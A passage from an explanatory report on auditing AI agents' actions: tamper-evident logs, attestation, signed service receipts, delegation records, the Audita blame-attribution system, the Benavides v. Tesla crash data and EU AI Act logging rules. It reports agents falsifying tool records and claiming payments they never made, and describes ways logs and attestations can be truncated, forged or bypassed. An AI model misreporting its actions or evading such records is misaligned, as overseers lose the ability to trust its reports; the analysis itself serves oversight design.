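Writing an entry to the shop's own disk protects it from some crashes, but the shop can still change or delete it. Zhou's software can prepare hashes of the log for an outside service to hold, but it never makes an action wait for that service. In a test with a 600-entry log, a hash of the first 400 entries, held by an outsider, made it possible to detect that the log had been cut to 350 entries. A cut to 550 went undetected because the missing entries came after the first 400.

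The third premise holds only if an outside party confirms receipt of each entry, or of a hash covering it, before the agent can act. Neither Zhou nor Nian and colleagues measured the delay this would cause. Confirmation from one nearby server might add little delay, but waiting for several witnesses or a blockchain could take seconds. Brömme's proposal to anchor high-impact actions immediately would limit how many actions had to wait, but the published description does not call for holding an action until its anchor is final.

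### Which records should exist by a given time

If a log contains permission to delete a table but no result, the result may be overdue, or the agent may still be working. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for distinguishing these cases, using rules fixed before anyone examines the evidence. Each rule states which event requires a record, who must supply it, what it must contain and when it must reach the person checking.

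They illustrate this with an invented request to disable a software account. The times below are in arbitrary units.

| Time | What happens | Effect on the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The system sends the request | A status report is due by 15 and a final result by 30 |
| 12 | A status report arrives, giving the outcome as unknown | The status report is no longer outstanding, but the final result still is |
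| 31 | The checker finds no final result | `INCOMPLETE` |
| 40 | A record arrives showing that the account was disabled by time 24 | The final result is no longer outstanding |
| 41 | The checker assesses the records again | `COMPLETE_WITHIN_SCOPE`, but the missed deadline remains on record |

The verdict at time 31 remains correct for that time, even though the missing record arrived later. It does not show whether the request succeeded. In this example, the account had already been disabled when the checker found the record missing.

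If the system had refused the request, the rules would have required only four records: the original intention, the exact request, the decision and the refusal. A missing final result would then be normal. But a checker needs positive evidence of a refusal and cannot infer one from missing records, since an operator could hide an action by withholding the later records.

The third possible verdict is `UNKNOWN`, which applies when no gap is proven but there is not enough evidence that all the required records exist. For example, even if the records for one attempt to disable the account are complete, the verdict on whether every attempt has its records is `UNKNOWN` if nobody has a reliable list of the attempts.

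The method cannot find an action that bypassed the gateway, because the rules require a record only when some event triggers them, and a checker who does not know about the event cannot know that a record is due. `COMPLETE_WITHIN_SCOPE` means only that the records satisfy the chosen rules. If the shop's rules never required a record of deletions, its log could get that verdict even if it recorded none. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to judge whether the rules suit their purpose. They tested the method only on invented cases.

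The method probably helps auditors most by letting them identify some missing entries as specific, dated failures. Signed syslog can show that message 42 is missing, but it does not specify that a deletion should have produced a message.

### What remote attestation can show

Even a well-designed gateway is no use to the shop's insurer if the shop has secretly replaced it with software that skips inconvenient entries. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which software a machine loaded. In a typical version:

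1. The insurer sends the machine a fresh random number, so that the machine cannot reuse an old answer.
2. The machine's security hardware signs that number together with a hash of the software it loaded.
3. The insurer checks the signature against the hardware manufacturer's certificate.
4. The insurer compares the hash with that of a logger it has already examined.

If the hashes match, the insurer has good evidence that the machine loaded the approved logger. This supports the premise that the gateway records each action before permitting it, provided the approved software works that way. The match is weaker evidence about what happens after startup, because an intruder may exploit a flaw in the logger without changing the code that the hardware measured at startup.

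Attestation often works alongside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that is meant to keep its contents secret even from the machine's administrator. Sardianos and colleagues propose keeping their recorders' signing keys in one. PunkGo protects against untrusted agents, and Zhang suggests that running it in such an environment would also protect against attackers who control the computer's system software. But an agent could still keep its actions out of the log by not submitting them.

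Attestation does not show that all of an agent's traffic passes through the logger. The shop could run an approved logger on one machine, with genuine attestations, and give an agent on another machine direct access to the database. The insurer would also need evidence from the database, or whoever runs it, that it accepts commands only from the logger.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported in *TEE.fail* that they had used physical access to a server to extract secret keys on which Intel's attestations depend. Someone with those keys could forge a convincing attestation for software running outside a protected environment. Intel and AMD consider attacks that require physical access out of scope for these hardware protections.

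That exclusion is reasonable if the suspect is an AI agent or a remote intruder, but it is a serious weakness if the suspect is an operator that owns the server. Renting the server from a cloud company would keep the operator away from the hardware, but the insurer would then have to trust the cloud company.

### Whether to stop the agent when logging fails

A gateway that records each action before permitting it must either block the action or allow it when it cannot write the record. In Zhou's tests, making the log file read-only caused the gateway to block the next action. Agent Flight Recorder lets the agent continue when the blockchain it uses for outside commitments is unavailable. Zhou's software blocks the action when local logging fails, but not when it fails to publish hashes.

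Stopping the agent when logging fails keeps unrecorded actions to a minimum. It also removes a reason to interfere with the log, because an agent that disables logging cannot then carry on unobserved. If the agent could continue without a log, a dishonest operator could also switch logging off before a questionable task and later blame the gap on a fault.

The drawback is that the agent becomes only as reliable as its logger. A full disk could halt every agent the shop runs, and anyone able to overload the logger could halt them deliberately. Kelsey and colleagues warn that an attacker might overwhelm a syslog collector by sending it too many messages. Stopping halfway through a task can also do harm. If the agent has taken the shop offline to reorganise its database, halting before the final step would leave the shop closed.

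The balance depends mainly on whether the action can be undone. Deleting a table without a record is hard to justify when waiting a few minutes would do no damage. The case for continuing is stronger when the agent is only reading data, or when its next step would return a system to a safe state. To apply such a rule, the gateway must tell these actions apart, but a script's effects may not be obvious from the command that starts it.

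If the agent does continue, someone later has to decide what the missing entries mean. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* includes a case in which an organisation loses an hour of approval records while moving them to new storage. The paper treats the lost log as a separate failure, but says that reporting the affected email as a violation would be an error, because it may have been approved. It does not settle who should bear the uncertainty when a log doesn't show what happened. In the shop's case, the insurance contract could settle this in advance by making the shop responsible for any period without a log. Even an honest shop would then have a reason to stop its agent when logging fails.

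## Whether an entry is true and who was responsible

A log can be complete and unaltered but still wrong. An entry is authentic if it has not changed since the logger wrote it, and true if the event happened as the entry describes. Hashes, signatures and witnesses test only for authenticity.

Suppose the shop tells its agent to pay a supplier $2,000. The agent's payment tool queues the payment, replies "ok" and crashes before contacting the bank. The harness records "Payment sent", and the shop anchors the log a minute later. The entry will pass every check from then on, although the bank never received the instruction.

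### Four events behind one entry

"Payment sent" could refer to any of four events, and an investigator has to keep them apart.

| Event | In this case | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes an action | It asks for a payment of $2,000 | The model's provider |
| The harness sends a command | It calls the payment tool | Whoever runs the tool |
| The harness receives a reply | The tool replies "ok" | Whoever runs the tool |
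| The payment takes effect | It never does | The bank and the supplier |

The first three events happened, or appeared to, and a careful log would record each one separately. The harness can't observe the fourth event, the effect. It infers the effect from the reply, so its entry is only as reliable as that reply.

A model can also claim to have made a payment without calling the tool. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a defence in which the software that runs the tools issues a signed receipt for each call, with hashes of the input and output. The model does not have the signing key, so it cannot produce a receipt for a call it invented.

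But the crashed payment tool would still have a genuine receipt for its "ok". A dishonest operator controls the signing software, so it could also create receipts for calls that never happened. An auditor who had the key could do the same, because the receipts use authentication codes, which are created and checked with the same key.

If a log quotes an agent as writing, "I paid because the invoice matched the order," the log may prove that the agent wrote this, but not that the invoice matched or that this was why the agent paid. An investigator should treat an agent's account of its reasons like testimony from a witness with a stake in the outcome, which may be valuable but needs checking. In the Hugging Face case, some of the transcripts that revealed the agents' motives also contained falsified tool records.

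### Receipts from the service that receives the request

The bank is the best source on whether it received the payment instruction. Figuera proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that an agent calls signs a receipt with its own key. If the bank used Sello, a payment would go through these steps:

1. The agent sends the bank its request with an authorisation token. The token contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner, and the token issuer's signature prevents anyone from substituting another key.
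2. The bank checks the token, then makes the payment or refuses it.
3. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and response, the time, and a result of "success", "error" or "denied".
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, then signs the encrypted version.
5. It submits the receipt to a public transparency log whose tree heads independent witnesses cosign.

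To find the receipts later, the owner hashes the token and searches the log for that hash. The owner then checks each receipt's inclusion proof and signature and decrypts its contents. Neither the agent nor its operator has the bank's key, so neither can forge a receipt. If the agent's log contains "Payment sent" but the bank's log entry is missing, the owner knows to investigate.

Someone who steals the bank's key could sign false receipts and date them before the theft. Sello therefore uses the time the log added a receipt, not the time written in it, to decide whether the bank had already revoked the key. False receipts that reach the log before the revocation would still pass.

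In Figuera's tests on a laptop, each receipt took up 467 bytes, and the median time was about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and 0.28 to check one. Checking 100,000 would take about 32 seconds. The log was simulated on the same machine, so these times exclude network delays. Figuera suggests that a service reply to the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. This avoids a delay but leaves a period when the service could still lose or withhold the receipt.

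### Where receipts fall short

The largest obstacle is that services have to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and says services currently have no reason to issue receipts. Regulation could require receipts, payment systems could refuse to settle transactions without them, or customers could pay more for services that provide them. Until most services issue receipts, a missing receipt is weak evidence of what the agent did.

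Collusion is harder to fix, because a bank working with the operator can sign a receipt for a payment that never took place. An action that involved several services should leave a receipt from each, so a lone receipt may look suspicious, but it doesn't prove collusion.

Some actions, such as deleting a file on the agent's own machine or a table in a database that the shop hosts itself, have no counterparty to sign anything. Figuera suggests that selected services could issue receipts at regular intervals, so that a gap would reveal suppression, but acknowledges that the operator could block these receipts too.

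An owner may also fail to find every receipt. A log operator could return ten matching receipts, each with a valid inclusion proof, and withhold another ten. To guard against this, the operator could sign a statement that its answer is complete, the owner could download and search the whole log, or services could submit each receipt to several logs. Sello's first version does none of these.

The protocol also assumes that the owner and the operator are different parties, as when a customer rents an agent from a hosting company. The shop is both owner and operator. Its insurer could use the token's hash to see which services had issued receipts, but would need the shop to decrypt them.

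Figuera compares seven other receipt systems and finds that none has the receiving service sign. This seems too strict, because Figuera describes one of them, Signet, in the same paper as letting the receiving server sign responses with its own key.

### Evidence bundles between organisations

A Sello receipt has only the service's signature, so a dishonest bank that had seen the agent's token could issue a receipt for a payment the agent never requested. Alshammari and Bahsi preserve the sender's signature and, if the parties' policy requires it, the receiver's. As in PeerReview, the sender's signature protects an honest party from invented requests.

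Their design collects the evidence for each message between two organisations' agents in a bundle, which a reviewer can check later without contacting either organisation. They specify what each item supports:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's signature | Who wrote the message | That anyone logged or received it |
| Inclusion proof and signed tree head | That the log contains the message | That the receiver got it |
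| Receiver's signed receipt | That the receiver accepted it for processing | That the requested action happened |
| Witness's signature | That the witness endorsed the tree head | That the receiver got the message |
| Consistency proof | That the log has only grown | That everyone sees the same log |
| Delegation chain | That the sender had authority from someone else | That the work was finished |

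A successful network response does not count as a receipt. In the payment example, "ok" from the tool would not support any claim about the bank. Even a signed receipt from the bank would show only that the bank had accepted the instruction, not that the supplier had received the money.

Alshammari and Bahsi tested a prototype on 300 invented healthcare cases. Each had four messages: a referral, an order for a scan, the result and an insurance claim. The checker accepted all 1,200 valid bundles and, in a separate test, rejected all 17 the researchers had deliberately damaged. A claim and the result it relied on together took up about 12 kilobytes, not counting a shared history of tree heads. Checking a claim took a median of 0.93 seconds.

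In a later test, the researchers kept a signed claim but replaced the scan result it relied on with another valid result for the same case and examination. An earlier version of the checker accepted the substitute all 50 times because every signature was genuine. The researchers then made the claim's signed text identify the exact result it relied on, and the new version rejected all 200 attempts to use the wrong evidence.

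The reviewer must also apply the policy the parties agreed on, because a bundle that fails under that policy can pass under one that does not require a receipt. The design assumes that the parties preserve the agreed policy and that nobody has stolen a key. It offers no protection if all the parties that produce the evidence collude.

### From a key to an actor

A valid signature on the payment request shows which key signed it, but the shop's agent, a second agent with the same credentials, a developer or an intruder might have used that key. The matching credentials in the Hugging Face case left the same doubt.

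Giving each agent its own key would narrow down who could be responsible for an entry. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that derives an agent's identifier from its public key, its provider's domain name and a timestamp. The agent signs each action, and a Merkle-tree log records it. Before acting on a request, the next agent checks that the log contains the earlier actions and that each signature matches the right agent. If either check fails, the next agent refuses to continue.

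Giving each agent its own signing key distinguishes one agent from another, but not an agent from an intruder who has copied its key. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, instead give the key to the software that hosts the agent. That software signs a hash of whatever the agent releases, so a manipulated model cannot sign on its own. The signature identifies the organisation that released the output, but does not show that the output was harmless or that the agent was free of outside manipulation.

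*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 30 deployed agent systems in which only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

### Following one delegation

Suppose Ann, the shop's manager, tells the shop's agent to remove old database tables but keep the orders. The agent passes the job to a second agent, run by a maintenance company, which deletes the orders table. Ann might have worded the permission too broadly, the first agent might have widened it, or the second might have exceeded it. To tell these apart, an investigator would need signed records of:

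- what Ann allowed, for how long, and whether the first agent could delegate it
- what the first agent passed on, and whether this stayed within Ann's limits
- whether the maintenance company accepted the task
- which permission the deletion command relied on, and whether it was still in force

*AI Identity* (April 2026) reported that no protocol could prove which person had authorised an action three or four steps down a chain of agents. Several proposals cover parts of the problem.

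*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a signed permission called a mandate. It specifies the person or organisation granting authority, the agent, the permitted tools, the limits on each tool and the period of validity. Ann's mandate could limit deletions to tables whose names begin with "old_" and require her to confirm each one. If the first agent issued a mandate to the second, it could narrow these terms but not widen them or drop the confirmation requirement. A gateway would check every tool call against the chain of mandates without using a language model.

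The system is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no test results. One unresolved question is how spending limits work when an agent delegates. If Ann lets an agent spend $2,000 and it gives five others the same limit, all five could comply and still spend $10,000 in total. *Provable Authority* (2026) addresses this by reserving part of a shared limit before each transaction.

Dalugoda's protocol records every step of the delegation in one token, along with the person's identity, a description of what they intended and an expiry time. Each new signature covers all the earlier steps, so nobody without the signing key can remove or change one undetected. But in the first version, the same key signs every step. Whoever holds it could invent a delegation, and the signatures do not show that the agent given a task accepted it. Dalugoda plans separate keys for a later version. An agent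 following malicious instructions could also record a real step with a misleading summary, which the protocol would not detect.

Liu and Yu consider the theft of the maintenance company's key. If only that company signed the delegation record, the thief could forge one showing that the shop requested the deletion. Liu and Yu require both organisations' signatures, so their checker rejects a record without the shop's. It would still accept a false record if both keys were stolen or both organisations colluded. Delegations within one organisation need only that organisation's signature, so it can rewrite its own part of the chain.

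The second signature adds little time. In 30 test tasks for each version, the average time was 771 milliseconds without evidence, 826 with one signature and 813 with two. One signature should not take longer than two, so much of the difference is probably random variation. But the first organisation has to be online, and the delegation fails if it does not sign. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* likewise describes a signature at every step as strong evidence, but not always enforceable when the agents run on different systems.

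The record that both organisations sign includes a hash of the second agent's output, so the shop signs only after that output exists. If the agent had already deleted the wrong table, the shop could refuse to sign, and the maintenance company would have no proof that the shop had requested anything. A mandate signed before the work began would give the company some protection.

### How Audita divides responsibility

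Several agents may have contributed to the loss. One may have passed on a bad list of tables, another may have deleted a table, and a third may have failed to check the list. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system for deciding how far each was responsible.

Each message in Audita's record contains its author, its content, references to the messages the author acted on, the effect the author expected and a signature. A Merkle tree protects the sequence. If somebody deletes a message that others refer to, its absence is visible. Audita then works as follows:

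1. An investigator defines the bad outcome, such as "the orders table no longer exists".
2. Audita follows the references back from that outcome and adds any required message that nobody sent, such as an objection from the checking agent.
3. It discards messages whose expected effect never occurred.
4. It looks for the smallest sets of messages or omissions that would have prevented the outcome if they had been different.
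5. It reruns the events with those changes to confirm the result.
6. It compares each party's conduct with duties registered for that party.

The degree of responsibility for a set of causes is

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| is the number of messages or omissions changed, and |W| is the number of other events that the test has to hold fixed. If two agents each send a command that would delete the table on its own, preventing the loss means changing both, so each gets a degree of ½. The degrees need not add up to one. If part of the record is missing, Audita gives a range instead of a single figure.

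Du and Chen's main theorem protects a party that follows its rules from being found culpable. Audita finds a party culpable only if the party helped cause the outcome and breached its registered duty, either through its own verified messages or by failing to send one. Other parties can conspire to make an innocent party a real cause of the outcome. For example, a dishonest agent could choose to delete the table only if it receives a routine message from the shop's agent. The table would have survived without that message, but the shop's agent would not be culpable because sending it breached no duty.

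The theorem follows almost directly from this definition of culpability. It is useful in practice because duties are restricted to those Audita can check from a party's own messages and the messages it acted on, without relying on accusations from others. Because of this restriction, Audita will not find an agent culpable if it follows every rule but causes serious harm through an honest mistake. Du and Chen prove that where such mistakes are possible, no standard of this kind can catch every harmful wrong output without also classing some conduct that followed the rules as culpable.

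### What the guarantee assumes

Du and Chen's guarantees depend on three assumptions, all difficult for ordinary agents to meet:

- Investigators can rerun the system exactly. This requires fixed model weights and random seeds, and running one test at a time. With a model on an outside provider's servers, Audita can offer only statistical evidence.
- All influence between the parties passes through recorded messages. In a test that moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, Audita missed some responsibility but did not blame anyone wrongly.
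- Nobody steals a signing key. Like PeerReview, Audita would treat anything an intruder signed with the shop's key as the shop's own conduct.

### How well Audita performed

The first experiments used six language-model agents to solve school mathematics problems. One planned, three solved, one combined the answers and one checked the result. The researchers introduced faults and measured how far each method's division of responsibility was from the correct one.

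| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| A language model that reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which share out credit or blame by average contribution | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

The comparison favours Audita because the researchers defined the correct division of blame with the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses. Under that definition, at least 95% of the failures had joint causes, so a method that names one culprit was bound to do badly. Shapley values were more accurate than Audita with the smallest model tested.

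The second set of experiments simulated robot accidents based on 42 public records. Audita divided responsibility correctly, according to the same theory, in every type of accident. In 300 accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita assigned no blame, but the language models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE". This is a good reason not to let a language model assign blame from a log without further checks.

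The researchers also tried to frame innocent parties. When they forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record, the method blamed an innocent party in all 450 trials, but forged entries in the signed record had no effect. In 600 other incidents, dishonest insiders with valid keys made a party that had followed the rules an actual cause of the harm, but Audita never found that party culpable.

Audita is much less effective on ordinary logs that nobody can rerun. On 184 such logs, a reduced version identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language models. The exact search also slows quickly as the number of possible causes grows, taking about one second with eight and about a minute with 14. An incident the size of the July 2026 intrusion would be far too large for it. Du and Chen have not tested Audita on physical robots or systems in commercial use.

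### Cause, authority and legal liability

Whether an agent caused a loss, whether it had authority to act and whether somebody is legally liable are separate findings, and each needs different evidence.

Causation is a question of fact, namely whether the orders table would still exist if the agent had acted differently. The database's records, signed receipts and reruns can help answer it. Authority depends on which permissions were in force when the command ran. An agent with a mandate to delete any table has authority to delete the orders table, even if doing so causes a disaster. Racioppi writes that such limits "bound *authority*, not *judgment*". An agent can also break a rule without causing any loss, for example by trying to delete a table that was already gone.

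Liability depends on law and contracts as well as these facts. The shop might have to compensate customers for something the maintenance company did, or an insurer might have to pay although it had no part in the accident. Racioppi's design also lets Ann approve an unauthorised action afterwards. Her approval could change the action's legal standing but not what happened, and the log would keep both the original decision and the later approval. Racioppi models mandates on the delegation of authority in Italian civil law, but says the legal interpretation is not settled.

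Du and Chen borrow duty, breach, causation and harm from the law of negligence and report each separately. They intend the result as evidence for courts, insurers and regulators, not as a decision on who must pay. When they changed only the registered duties, the causal findings stayed the same, but the culpability finding changed in about 70% of the cases they tested. An operator that writes the duties for everyone involved can therefore influence who is blamed without altering the log.

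## Who keeps, discloses and erases the record

Investigators need the log entries that describe an accident to divide responsibility for it. If the shop has lost those entries or refuses to release them, an anchored hash cannot replace them.

With Agent Flight Recorder, for example, the shop could lose the full events and still have a valid chain of short records. The surviving records would show that the agent used the database tool at 10:02, but not whether it read the orders or deleted them. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can recover the content if the only copy is gone.

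### Why an entry may be missing

| Reason | Example | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A disk fails and the shop has no other copy. | Unrelated data vanished from the same disk. |
| Scheduled deletion | The shop deletes all logs after six months, and the insurer asks in the seventh. | The schedule predates the accident, and other logs of the same age are gone too. |
| Refusal | The shop has the entry but will not release it. | A copy or a receipt turns up elsewhere. |
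| Partial disclosure | The shop releases the approval but not the deletion. | The sequence numbers have a gap. |

The insurer may find it hard to tell whether the shop is withholding an entry, has lost it or deleted it on schedule, because in each case the insurer asks for the entry and doesn't get it. A dishonest shop can say it lost an entry that it is refusing to hand over. It can also choose a short deletion schedule because it expects complaints, and the deletions will then look routine.

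### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a car crash shows how long it can take to establish that a record still exists. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S equipped with the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally sends the company a "snapshot" of its data, and the company can use it to make a video of what the car detected.

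*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes what happened to this snapshot. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla supplied camera video and diagnostic logs but said it did not have the snapshot. It had searched its servers for the identification numbers of the car's Autopilot computer and of the trip, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

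The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data since before the plaintiffs first asked for it.

Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt of the crash data within moments, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. An Autopilot engineer testified that somebody at Tesla had probably acted to delete the copy in the central database as well. A hacker working with the plaintiffs found the car's copy within minutes of opening a duplicate of the car computer's contents, which also included Tesla's confirmation of receipt.

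Tesla told the court that its mistake was reasonable or, at worst, negligent. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any wrongdoing. He argued that Tesla had no reason to hide the data, because it showed that the driver would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately withholding the snapshot and trying to destroy it.

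In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or destroyed data. She attributed the delay to negligence and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the data. She refused to decide the case in the plaintiffs' favour as a penalty, partly because they had received everything well before the trial.

In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and awarded $243 million against it. Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the evidence about the missing data was irrelevant and had misled the jury (Condon, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). The judge upheld the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla,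 Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

With only a hash of the snapshot, the police could have proved that the snapshot existed, but the plaintiffs needed the second copy to show what the car had detected. The confirmation in the car also served as a receipt, because it contradicted Tesla's belief that the car had sent nothing. If Tesla's account is right, its servers kept the record for years while its staff could not find it, so a promise to retain logs does little good without a reliable way to search them.

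### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has logging rules for "high-risk" systems, which include some systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The rules probably wouldn't cover an agent that tidies a shop's database. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it or markets it under its own name, from its deployer, the operator that uses it.

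| Provision | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for the same minimum period |

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires logs to cover events that help people identify risks and substantial changes to an AI system, follow its performance after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation. It lists specific items to record only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

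Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-evident. A plain text file that an administrator can edit could meet its wording if the file contains the relevant events. Bindschaedler and colleagues also read the article as containing no cryptographic requirement.

The Act leaves the logs with the companies whose conduct may be in question, rather than with an outsider. Its retention duties, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and *Article 26*, require providers and deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A hosting company that is neither provider nor deployer may have no duty under these two articles, even if it holds the only useful log.

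Six months is also short for a legal dispute. The Benavides family sued almost two years after the crash, so a company that kept its logs for exactly six months would have deleted them about 18 months before the lawsuit. The Act requires a longer period where the system's purpose calls for one, but leaves companies to judge what that means.

These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

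Companies also lack detailed technical standards for logging. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, which suggests that it did not expect the standards to be ready by the original date.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) argues that no standard exists for how autonomous agents should log their actions, and proposes one. Version 01, from August 2026, requires twelve fields in every record.

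| Fields | Contents |
|---|---|
| `record_id`, `session_id`, `parent_record_id` | Identifiers for the record, the agent's session and the previous record |
| `timestamp` | When the event happened |
| `agent_id`, `agent_version` | Which agent acted, and which version of its software |
| `action_type`, `action_detail` | One of seven types, such as a tool call, a decision or a delegation, with details |
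| `outcome` | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
| `trust_level` | How thoroughly others have verified the agent's identity, from L0 to L4 |
| `record_phase` | Whether the logger wrote the record before, during or after the action |
| `prev_hash` | The hash of the previous record |

Version 01 of the draft added the `record_phase` field. Under the previous version, a logger could write everything afterwards and still comply, so a logged refusal did not prove that anything had stopped the action. For high-risk systems, the draft now requires one record of the decision before an agent changes anything outside itself, moves money or delegates a task, and another record of the outcome afterwards.

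At the end of a session, the logger should write a closing record containing the number of records and a hash of the whole session. The draft recommends storing that hash in a separate append-only system. As in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, a missing closing record could mean truncation or a crash.

The draft makes signatures and timestamps from an outside authority optional, and its worked example, a £500 payment, has neither. As with any plain hash chain, whoever controls such a log can rewrite the records and recompute the hashes. Operators that do sign must use ECDSA, an older method that is not one of NIST's post-quantum standards.

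For agents at trust level L2 and above, Sharif recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the log and sign it with its own key, reasoning that this component has no incentive to omit or alter records. That may hold when the agent is the suspect, but if the shop runs the gateway, it controls what is recorded and may have its own reasons to omit or alter records. The implementation notes also recommend that someone other than the operator control an append-only copy. They suggest an outside auditor or a compliance team, though a compliance team could still work for the shop.

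The draft recommends keeping logs for 12 months for high-risk systems and 6 months for others. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year, so storage costs are no obstacle.

The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, which is a bigger problem for investigators. The entry for the shop's deletion would name the database tool and give a hash of `DROP TABLE orders`, but would not contain the command itself. The shop may keep the original in a separate system, but if it deletes that copy, the insurer has only the hash.

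Sharif also gets three things wrong about the AI Act. Sharif places the six-month minimum in Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26(6), and says Article 12 requires loggers to follow recognised standards, but the article does not. The paper also gives August 2026 as the start date, although Sharif issued this version three weeks after the postponement took effect.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that the IETF publishes but has not necessarily endorsed. The IETF's page for the March version by Sharif lists it as an individual submission that is not in any of the IETF's publication streams. Version 01 expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. An operator can use the format today but cannot claim to follow an adopted internet standard.

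### Early voluntary practice

Some developers have started to offer tamper-evident logs without waiting for the law to require them. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a free Python package by Brian Kuan that records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain. A developer can add the package to an agent with one line of code, and anyone with the resulting file can check the chain without a key.

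Halo-record keeps hashes of the values an agent handles and a redacted summary. It redacts by looking for common formats of passwords and personal data. A customer's name has no fixed format, so some personal data could remain in the summary.

Kuan expects companies that sell agents to adopt the package because it "closes deals". A customer's security team wants to know what an agent did with the customer's data, and a log the team can test is better evidence than a written assurance. In August 2026, though, he described most adopters as engineers and security researchers trying it out.

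A seller could still delete a day's entries and recompute the remaining hashes, so an outside witness has to store the number of records and the latest hash at regular intervals. Kuan plans to fund the project by charging for this witness service, so a seller that relied on it would be paying the witness to its own records.

Kuan also says that AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logging while an agent is running, and that insurers are starting to ask about it. He has a commercial interest in such demand, so his account is weak evidence of how common the practice is. If he describes the requirement correctly, it goes further than Article 12 on tamper evidence, but it binds only companies that choose to follow the standard.

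### Disclosing three entries out of a thousand

An insurer that investigates one deletion does not need to read everything the shop's agent did that month. The 1998 scheme by Schneier and Kelsey could already give an auditor keys to individual entries. Agent Flight Recorder can do the same by deriving its encryption keys in two steps from one master secret:

Kₜ = derive(master secret, batch number t)

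kₜ,ᵢ = derive(Kₜ, event number i)

Each event has its own key, kₜ,ᵢ, derived from the batch key, Kₜ. The derivation is one-way, so someone with an event's key cannot recover the batch key or find the keys of other events.

Suppose the log has 1,000 entries in batches of 100, and the insurer wants entry 412 (an employee's approval), entry 413 (the deletion) and entry 871 (an attempt to restore the table). The shop sends the three encrypted events, their keys, the short records and the inclusion proofs. The insurer decrypts each event and checks it against its anchored batch.

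The insurer can now read three entries and be confident that they match what the shop committed to. It still can't read the other 997. It could read many more if the shop released a more powerful key.

| Key released | Entries the insurer could read |
|---|---|
| The keys for entries 412, 413 and 871 | 3 |
| The batch keys for entries 401–500 and 801–900 | 200 |
| The master secret | 1,000 |

A court order requiring the shop to hand over the two batch keys would therefore expose 197 unrelated entries. For this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the method as suitable for cooperative audits but not for compelled disclosure of everything.

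Reading the log also depends on the shop's cooperation, because the shop holds the keys and no proof can force it to release one. If it sends the wrong key for entry 413, the hash will not match, so the insurer will know that it does not have the original text but still won't be able to read what the agent did.

The insurer also has to know which entries to request. The short records give the tool and the time, so the insurer could ask for every database call around 10:02. But if the agent had deleted the table through a script, the short record would show only an ordinary shell command. The shop could release the entries that support its claim and leave the insurer to find that command among hundreds of others. OpenAI's terms for outside investigators created a similar difficulty, because the investigators could request data but not search the company's systems.

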